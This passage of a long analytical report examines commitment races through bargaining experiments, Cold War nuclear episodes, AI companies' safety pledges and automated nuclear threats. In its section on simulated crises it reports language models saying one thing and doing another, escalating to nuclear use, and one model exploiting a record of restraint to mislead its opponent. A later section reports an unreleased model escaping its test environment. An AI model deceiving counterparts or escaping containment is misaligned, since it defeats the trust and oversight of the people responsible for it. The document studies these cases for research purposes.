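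Responders still benefited from being able to commit. By the end, they earned about 2.3 euros more per round than in the usual game if only they could commit, and about 2.4 euros more if both could. But proposers earned no less, because the responders' gains came from agreements that would otherwise have failed. Compared with the usual game, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. At 10 euros per agreement, that increase is worth 2.1 to 2.6 euros to the average pair. This may be partly because a commitment reveals the responder's minimum, which a proposer in the usual game has to guess.

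When both could commit, nearly all the proposers and responders ended up committing to 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair agreed, although they could have clashed by, for example, each demanding 7. Pairs needed practice to agree this often. Agreement became about two percentage points more likely with each round, so failures must have been much more common at the start.

Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a taste for fairness can't fully explain these results, since it should have restrained the proposers in the usual game just as much. They think reciprocity fits them better, meaning that people are kind to those who leave them good options and spiteful to those who take such options away. A responder who commits to more than 6 euros makes an even split impossible, and a resentful proposer may then prefer no deal.

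The payments also made it cheap for proposers to act on their resentment. If a responder demands 7 euros, the proposer gets 5 by accepting and 2 by refusing, so refusing costs him 3 euros and the responder 7. In the usual game, a responder offered 5 euros would have to give up all 5 to reduce the proposer's payoff by the same 7. In Chlaß and Miettinen's model, proposers can be spiteful enough to reject any demand above 6 euros at a level of spite where responders would still accept 4.

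Their other explanation is that people care whether both sides have similar freedom to choose, and want compensation if they have less. A test of moral reasoning gave this some support. In the usual game, responders who put more weight on equal rights set higher minimums.

### Commitments with a way out

Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders commit to a minimum and decide how binding to make it by choosing a penalty for accepting less. Someone who demands 6 with a penalty of 2, for example, would still do better to accept an offer of 4 than refuse, because accepting leaves 2.

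Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders did so. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to make only partly credible commitments. People may therefore pass up a binding threat even when it would benefit them.

In another version, the responder learned the proposer's minimum share before committing. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this information did not change the responders' commitments. That is a problem for the argument about races, which assumes that a party adjusts to a commitment it has seen. The proposers did adjust their offers, but the responders apparently ignored the other side's position when choosing their own. If governments behaved like the responders, they could clash even if news of each commitment arrived instantly.

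The Jena results point the other way, though only slightly. Responders there asked for about 0.3 euros less when proposers could commit too.

Negotiators can also bind themselves by sending someone else to bargain. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, in which one side could use a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Using a delegate helped that side, whether it was making the offer or responding to it. An AI agent with known instructions might give its owner a similar advantage.

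Early commitment may also do less harm to cooperation than theory predicts. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model of negotiations over a public good in which neither side knows how much contributing would cost the other. The model predicts that agreement is less likely if one side commits on its own beforehand. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people who were not only maximising their payoffs.

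### Choosing when to move

To test whether people hurry to commit, an experiment has to let them choose when to move. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) gave 70 participants in Berlin this choice in *To commit or not to commit*, where they played firms deciding how much to produce. The experiment used Hamilton and Slutsky's stricter timing game, in which a player who moves early doesn't know whether the other is also moving early.

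The payoffs were almost the same as in the quantity game described earlier, where a leader produces 12 units, its follower produces 6, and players who move at the same time produce 8 each. If both produce 12, neither earns anything.

The predicted outcome, with one leader and one follower, occurred in only about 5% of pairings. In the main version, players could choose any whole number from 3 to 15. They committed early 61% of the time, but fewer than a tenth of these commitments were to 12 units. Players who committed to 12 earned 32.5 on average, compared with 59.4 for those who committed to 8 and 53.5 for those who waited. One participant often produced 12 at first, but chose 8 in each of the last ten rounds.

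Followers were a large part of the reason. In a simpler version, players could produce only 6, 8 or 12 units. One player committed to 12 while the other waited in 27 cases. In 17 of them, the follower produced more than its best reply of 6, usually 8. Choosing 8 instead of 6 reduced the follower's payoff from 36 to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48. Followers produced more than 6 in 6 of 12 cases during the first five rounds and in 11 of 15 during the last five, so they became less willing to give in with experience.

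From the outcomes of the simpler version, we can calculate what leading and following were actually worth:

| | Average payoff of the player who committed (L) | Average payoff of the player who waited (F) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early commitment to 12 units** | 52 | 30 |
| **Early commitment to 8 units** | 64 | 63 |

When both players waited, they averaged 66 each (S). Because followers resisted, committing to 12 was worse than if neither player had committed, but it was still much better than having the other player commit to 12. If two such players were racing in real time, each might still hurry to commit because it expected the other to, much as DARPA hurried in the funding example.

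Followers also punished leaders more harshly than in an earlier experiment by Huck and colleagues, in which the researchers assigned the roles. People may resent a rival who takes the lead more than one who is assigned it.

Resentment may not be the whole explanation. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) reproduced the main features of these results with a model in which players think only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes. In their model, with a realistic amount of reasoning, the predicted leader-follower outcome disappears, and some players commit to more than 8 but less than 12 units. It matters which explanation is right because AI systems that reason further ahead than the students might give in more readily to leaders, unless they were also inclined to punish leaders.

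Fonseca and colleagues tested the other timing game, in which firms announce their timing first and, in theory, should both choose to move early. But given how participants behaved after announcing their timing, the game had two stable outcomes, one in which both players moved early and one in which both waited. A player who expected the other to wait had no reason to move early.

### Threats on one side and on both

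*Social Psychological Threat Research* (Ramsey, 1974) describes an experiment on a more direct kind of threat, which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published in 1960. Two players each ran a trucking company and earned more by delivering quickly. Depending on the version, neither player, one player or both could block the other's way along a road.

Pairs did best when neither player could block the road, less well when one could, and worst when both could. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order and adds that players maximised their payoffs only when neither could threaten. Letting players communicate didn't overcome the effect, although in later experiments players did better if researchers had taught them to make fair proposals.

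In a 1965 experiment, Hornstein found that players made more threats when they had much more power than their opponent. Threats became considerably rarer as the two players became more equal, even though they could still do each other a lot of harm. Deutsch later accepted that threats do not always make conflict worse, for instance if the target considers them legitimate.

The trucking game varied whether players could threaten each other, not whether they could bind themselves to a threat or who committed first. It suggests that threats provoke resistance and counter-threats, but it doesn't show that players race to make them.

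The trucking game's results also seem to conflict with those from Jena, where pairs agreed most often when both sides could commit. One likely reason is that the students in Jena could protect themselves with a commitment that still allowed an even split. In the trucking game, a player who blocked the road in self-defence still held up deliveries.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

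In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the large language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do but were free to do something else.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half of the time. When little was at stake, Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would.

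Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes this as threatening nuclear strikes, but Payne's category also includes alerts and posturing. The rates of actual nuclear use are more worrying. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

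All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Payne found that the models' threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver swerves once he believes that the other will not. However, the models' announcements did not bind them, and neither side could act before the other within a turn. The results are therefore evidence about how aggressive these models were and how they used their reputations, but not about whether they would have given in to a threat that the other side could no longer withdraw.

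The games also show how a rival can exploit restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restrained actions and then took them. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of these games. Its restraint worked much like unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although GPT-5.2 was free to stop.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. Gemini was misled by GPT-5.2's record of restraint, as it would not have been by a binding commitment. Payne notes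 that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not account for all of the change.

Payne also describes earlier studies of aggressiveness in language models. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. These differences suggest that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's, but they concern willingness to cooperate or escalate, not the use of binding commitments.

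### Agents that learn to make agreements

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* gave AI agents a way to bind themselves. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself and sees what the others propose. Each agent then decides whether to accept the combined plan. The plan is binding only if they all accept; otherwise, they all choose freely.

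In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, if both agents propose to cooperate, each gets 3 by accepting the plan, compared with 1 if the plan fails and both defect. If only one proposes to cooperate, it will refuse the plan, which would give it 0. The paper proves that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under these rules, and the best one for both agents.

During training, the agents also accounted for how their proposals affected the others' willingness to accept. In several kinds of social dilemma, they earned more than agents that learned independently, and did better than agents that could agree to transfer rewards to each other or follow a mediator's recommendations.

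Each agent was trying to maximise its own reward, so cooperation didn't depend on a sense of fairness like the one that seems to have restrained the students in Jena. But no agent could bind itself to a threat or force the others to respond to a commitment it had already made, and these are the moves that start a commitment race. The experiment shows that self-interested agents can learn to use mutual restraint commitments, but not whether they would still do so if they could also commit to threats.

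### Small stakes and obvious fair shares

Participants in the laboratory lost very little money by resisting a greedy leader. In the simpler game of Huck and colleagues, a follower who produced 8 units instead of 6 gave up the equivalent of 0.40 German marks, and only two of the ten rounds counted towards the participants' pay. A government that defies a nuclear threat could lose its country. The experiments are therefore better evidence about disputes where refusing does little harm to the one who refuses, such as those over trade or the terms of a treaty, than about threats to a state's survival.

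Governments also face pressures that students in a laboratory do not. According to Ramsey, bargainers in one experiment who lost face in front of an important audience were more likely to retaliate against a threat. Leaders usually have voters, allies and other rivals watching them, so they might refuse to give in to a threat even when refusing is very dangerous.

The students also had an obvious fair share to settle on, 6 of the 12 euros. Another reasonable standard was to divide the 10-euro gain from agreement equally, giving the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer who committed to that division would have clashed with a responder who committed to 6. States often have many more standards to choose from, as in the earlier example of unequal missile forces.

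States also have less chance to learn from their mistakes than the students in Jena, who could fail to agree in one round and try again with someone else a few minutes later. The early rounds, before the students had learned to avoid clashes, may be a better guide than the late ones to how states would handle a new kind of irrevocable commitment.

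## How restraint pledges by states and AI companies have spread or stalled

If committing to restraint first brings no special reward, governments and companies are unlikely to rush to be first. They are likely to go first mainly when they have little to lose. Public pledges mostly fit this pattern, although a few governments and companies have also wanted credit for being first.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

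On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons but would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and British kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September.

By then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered, on 22 August, to suspend US tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. Britain made a similar offer. Both sides then tested as much as they could before the deadline, and the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

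The United States and the Soviet Union hurried to test rather than to stop testing, but there was also some competition over who would announce a halt first. A week before the Soviet announcement, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, expected it and urged President Eisenhower to promise first that the United States would stop after its coming test series. Dulles was worried about world opinion, so in his view at least, the first to pledge restraint would gain something at the other's expense. Defence and atomic energy officials objected, and the prospect of that gain wasn't enough to persuade Eisenhower to make the promise.

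The moratorium lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It began two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, which suggests that it had been preparing for months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Each side had made its restraint depend on the other's, but this gave little protection against a rival that could prepare in secret.

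### The nuclear reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make these steps conditional on its answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and further measures, including a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

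This was close to unconditional restraint, and it worked quickly, but Bush was giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. The United States had kept many of them for a war in Europe against the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved that July.

Bush had a reason to hurry. The Soviet Union was breaking up after the failed coup in Moscow in August, and he wanted its leaders to gather their scattered weapons while they still had the authority. A treaty would have taken too long. He gained by acting early, but he would presumably have been just as pleased if Gorbachev had gone first.

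Neither side could verify the other's cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. This mattered less because the United States had wanted to get rid of most of these weapons anyway.

### Destroying satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced an unconditional pledge that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Canada made the same pledge three weeks later, and by late 2023, 37 states had made it, including the United States and every member of the European Union.

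That number makes the pledge look more successful than it was, because most of the states that joined had no means of destroying a satellite with a missile. Only four states have ever done so: the United States, Russia, China and India. Of these, only the United States has joined. When the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment in December 2022, 155 voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

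The United States gave up little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge left it free to keep anti-satellite missiles, develop them and even use them in a war. It also has more satellites at risk from debris than any other country. Russia and China, which have their own draft treaty on weapons in space, complained that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves. They were partly disputing which rule states should adopt, and the United States had gone first with one that suited it.

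### AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it did not yet have adequate safeguards. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls such promises "if-then commitments", because they apply only if a model becomes dangerous enough. A company could therefore make one in 2023 without slowing down.

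OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed after eight months. Looking back on its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it aimed for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and counts these two policies as a success. The governance researchers Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have now adopted such frameworks.

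But the policies that followed varied in strictness. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the first version of Google DeepMind's policy let the company decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous model would need. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development "or implement additional protocols".

Anthropic may have gained something by publishing its policy first. Williams and Freund note that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that writes the template is more likely to face rules it already follows. Still, there is little sign that Anthropic's rivals had been hurrying to publish a policy before it did.

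### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

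Its accompanying post gives reasons besides competition. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens.

The old commitment was never that firm. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Williams and Freund explain that a later version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, though they acknowledge that many people believed the commitment was binding.

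Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what its competitors do. Under the old one, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short. Under the new one, it keeps its existing safeguards but will delay its most capable models to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones have contained catastrophic risk. If every company followed the old policy, they could all remain strict, whereas under the new one each could wait indefinitely for the others to act first.

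The new policy has one provision that could break this deadlock. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will do this only while it believes it has a significant lead. A company with such a lead is best placed to restrain itself first because it can delay without falling behind.

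### Whether one company's restraint would help

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) contains a model that helps test Anthropic's argument. In the model, two companies each choose when to release an AI system. The longer a company works on its system, the better and safer the system becomes, but the company that releases first gets the larger share of the market.

Suppose that share is 60%, that a system makes 63% of its possible improvement in the first year, and that the companies discount future profits at 10% a year. A company without a rival would release after about 29 months. With a rival, the first release comes after about nine months, because a company that waited longer would risk letting the other go first. From Qi's formulas we can work out what happens if one company binds itself to wait 29 months. Profits here are percentages of what a company without a rival would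 earn:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 40 | 40 |
| **Only A binds itself to wait** | 40 | 60 |
| **Both wait and release together** | 50 | 50 |

A loses nothing by making the commitment, because racing had already used up the advantage of being first. But B gets all the gain. So L and S are both 40, F is 60, and each company would rather the other made the commitment.

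A's restraint would also make B's system safer. B was hurrying only because it feared that A would release first, so once A is committed to waiting, B can take almost 29 months too. This contradicts the claim that restraint by one company is useless, but it depends on there being only two companies. If B still has to worry about a third, B and the third company will keep racing, and A will fall behind. Anthropic has several serious rivals, so its argument is more convincing than it would be if it had only one.

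Qi also finds that companies can keep to a joint delay if each can see the others' promises and detect violations, because the prospect of retaliation then deters cheating.

### Proposals for shared limits

Within months of Anthropic's revision, the leading companies were calling for restraint that would bind them all. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first of them to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow development, The Decoder reported. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow down. According to Axios, they said no company could risk slowing down alone.

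A company can call for a joint pause without committing to much, because it doesn't have to do anything if the others refuse. Such calls are therefore easy to copy, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would give up.

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably within days. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that applies to everyone may help the leader stay ahead, so Amodei's concern could be sincere and still benefit his company.

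OpenAI has slowed down at times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment in which it was being tested. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But it was reacting to its own accidents, and it had not committed to stay paused until its rivals paused too.

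OpenAI and Anthropic next shared information. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted companies to use this measure in setting common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind".

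OpenAI gained some public credit in the meantime. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company and quoted others who had done so, including Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on commitment races. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that OpenAI had shared "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic replied four days after Mowshowitz's post. The timing doesn't show that embarrassment prompted the reply, but praise for one company at a rival's expense could make companies want to disclose first.

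On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as a way to keep people in control. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment that every leading company should be willing to make.

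The proposal doesn't yet bind OpenAI to much. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity, which doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without crossing the limit, and the limit would restrict a company less if it was good at this kind of training. The two companies may both want restraint and still prefer different rules, as one would expect from Fearon's model of bargaining between states.

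Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors, might also prevent a coordinated pause. A company can lawfully hold back on its own, but its rivals can then take advantage. If it makes its restraint depend on theirs, the arrangement may look like an illegal agreement.

### Waiting, copying and taking credit

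The clearest example of parties waiting for each other to commit to restraint is among AI companies since 2026. Several have said that they would accept a slowdown if others did too, but that they could not risk slowing down alone. Nuclear testing in 1958 was a less clear example, because each side offered to stop, but on a date that suited its own programme.

The satellite pledge and the early safety policies spread mostly by imitation, among states and companies that gave up little by joining. Bush's cuts in 1991 also carried little risk. Unlike the satellite pledge, they drew a response from the state whose restraint mattered most. The Soviet Union probably responded because it too had reasons to want the weapons under control.

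Prestige and the chance to set the standard have sometimes made going first attractive, but in these cases they seem to have affected the timing and wording of pledges more than the willingness to make a real sacrifice. Dulles wanted to announce a halt to nuclear tests before the Soviet Union did, but he proposed starting it only after the next American tests.

We can't tell from a handful of cases how often others follow a pledge of restraint. Governments and companies are more likely to make a pledge when they would give up little or when they expect others to follow. We also remember pledges better when others followed them. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union, after extending its halt several times, resumed in February 1987. People discuss this episode much less than the 1991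 cuts, though it is better evidence of what can happen when one side gives up something the other wants to keep.

Lists of public pledges probably understate how often the fear of going first prevents restraint. If two governments would each accept a limit but neither will propose it first, their missed agreement may leave no public record.

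## Which dangers of automated commitment depend on the race

The argument's fifth premise is that automated commitment is dangerous mainly because rivals race to threaten each other. If that is right, most of the danger should disappear when only one side can commit, since it has nobody to race against. We can also ask how much danger would remain if rivals still raced but people rather than machines carried out their commitments.

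### What automation changes

A machine that its owner cannot stop makes a commitment harder to revoke. This strengthens the incentive to commit first, because committing first helps only if the other side believes the commitment can't be revoked. It also makes threats more attractive to a party with no rival to beat, since its target is more likely to give in. The exception is a party that doubts its target will give in. In the coin game, such a party did better with a device that would probably not go off.

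Automation also removes people who might refuse to carry out a threat. A leader who threatens something monstrous usually depends on officers who might disobey, and the target may be counting on that. Replacing the officers with software makes the threat more believable, which again makes committing first more valuable. But it also removes a check on leaders, including those who have no rival.

Machines can also commit faster. A government that needs months to pass a law gives its rivals time to pass their own first. If it could bind itself in a minute, its rivals would get no warning, so each government would have more reason to commit before seeing any sign that another was about to. But speed alone doesn't create a race. When L and F are equal, as they are when both sides offer the same restraint, nobody gains from the extra speed.

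Software can follow much more detailed instructions than most human delegates can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices that act on complex conditions. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, whereas a person can't forget at will. The same ability could also let someone attach complicated demands to a threat, which might make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common. Detailed commitments strengthen the incentive to commit first mainly by letting the leader choose terms that the follower will only just accept.

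It is less certain that machines will make commitments easier to check. One agent could in theory read another's code, or run it on many inputs to see what it would do, but according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, this kind of mutual transparency has no practical uses yet. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that even the engineers who build generative AI struggle to explain its outputs, and that armed forces have reasons to keep their systems secret. If checking did become easier, the incentive to be first would grow, because a follower can give way only to a commitment it knows about, but clashes would become rarer, as in the timing model.

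### A survey of British politicians and voters

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the orders were real.

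The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The later surveys left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while the MPs read both. Automating the threat had these effects:

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
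|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line** | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower | No significant change | 9 points lower |
| **Estimated chance of an accidental launch if NATO does not cross it** | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine. The MPs may also have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

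The threat often failed anyway, with 42% to 47% of the public in the first survey supporting crossing the line, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz think this was partly because NATO's members have already promised to defend one another. In the coin game, the target could protect itself by committing before the threat arrived. The target here had also committed first, though not irrevocably.

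*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compared these threats with a vaguer one that didn't mention nuclear weapons. An automated nuclear threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than the vague threat did. But in the 2023 survey, neither effect was significant when the automated threat was compared with a nuclear threat that Putin controlled. A state that has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat may therefore provoke little extra hostility by automating it.

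The survey shows that a state could gain something from automating a threat even without a race, because nobody in the scenario was trying to automate one before Russia did. In the terms used earlier, the survey is evidence that L can be higher than S, but it is not evidence about whether L is higher than F.

It also suggests how a single automated threat could do harm. Suppose NATO would cross the line 50% of the time if Putin were in control, and automation would lower this to 41%. If Putin would launch 39% of the time after NATO crossed the line, the overall chance of a launch would be about 20%. A machine that launched every time NATO crossed the line would raise it to 41%. Automation would make a launch less likely only if Putin would have launched after more than 82% of crossings.

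The public fears accidents. In the 2023 survey, automation raised participants' estimates of the chance of a launch by about as much whether or not NATO crossed the line. By their estimates, crossing it therefore added no more danger with automation than without it, but automation still made them less willing to cross. They may have hoped that Russia would turn the machine off if NATO backed down, or they may simply have been more frightened.

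A target that thought it through might react differently. Lonergan notes that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance, so that the target believes it will be safe if it complies. She argues that delegating decisions to AI may destroy this reassurance if the decisions are hard to reverse. If a machine would strike 10% of the time after a refusal and 8% of the time after compliance, complying would reduce the risk of a strike by only two percentage points.

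### When only one side can commit

Automated commitments can clash only if both sides can make them, so a race clearly matters for this harm. It also matters for the related harm of fixing terms too early, because a party that fears its rival will soon bind itself has a reason to do so first, even if it hasn't worked out what it wants. Without a rival, it can take its time, although a government might still lock in a policy hastily to stop its successors from changing it.

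Extortion is a danger even without a race. An extortionist might threaten to reveal private information gathered by AI surveillance, or to hack into a company's AI systems and restrict what they can do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such extortion could become easier and more widespread if AI improves cyberattacks faster than it improves defences. Most victims would have no way to commit to refusing.

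A race can protect the target of extortion. If only A can commit in the coin game, A always gets the coin. If B can commit too and each is equally likely to be first, B keeps the coin half the time. B is therefore better off with the race as long as the two rarely clash by committing without seeing each other's commitment. If a clash annihilates both, with a payoff of −100 each, B prefers the race only when the chance of a clash is below about 0.5%.

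Taking away either A's ability to threaten or B's ability to refuse would end the race, but only the first would protect B from both extortion and annihilation. The second would prevent the clash but guarantee that A could take the coin. A rule that only the strongest state may use automated commitments would end the race in the second way.

### False alarms

A machine can also carry out a threat by mistake. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists several ways AI might upset relations between nuclear powers, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the loss of human checks on escalation. None of these requires two sides racing to commit.

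The standard example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, but it's unclear how automatic it was. Blair based an early account, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), on interviews with people who had designed and operated it. He wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". During an exercise on 13 November 1984, a radio station in the Moscow military district sent a launch order to a rocket, which relayed it in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

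*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes more human involvement. Under the Soviet procedure, leaders who suspected an attack could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible without ordering one. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch itself, but only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the military's central command post were gone. We don't know how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have had.

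According to Soviet documents that Podvig cites, officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they could switch on in a crisis and announce to the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea didn't win enough support among leaders, and the system never operated this way. Podvig cautions that the record is incomplete and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

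The mode that the Soviet leaders rejected best fits the argument about races because it would have been a visible threat, carried out by a machine, against a rival that could have built something similar. The system they did operate was a poor bargaining tool, since they did not try to explain their command procedures to the United States.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the Soviet retaliation system, as saying that it "wasn't fully automatic". He said its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. Leaders who know that their forces can retaliate without them can wait to find out whether a warning is real, so a partly automated commitment might make war by false alarm less likely.

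They might have needed time to judge whether a warning was real, as in the false alarm of 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

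Schwartz and Horowitz repeat a common account in which Petrov kept the warning from his superiors, who might otherwise have ordered immediate retaliation. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes this. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov reported his judgement that this one was false. At least three higher command centres would then have assessed the alarm. Even if they had all believed it, the Soviet Union would have issued only the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching.

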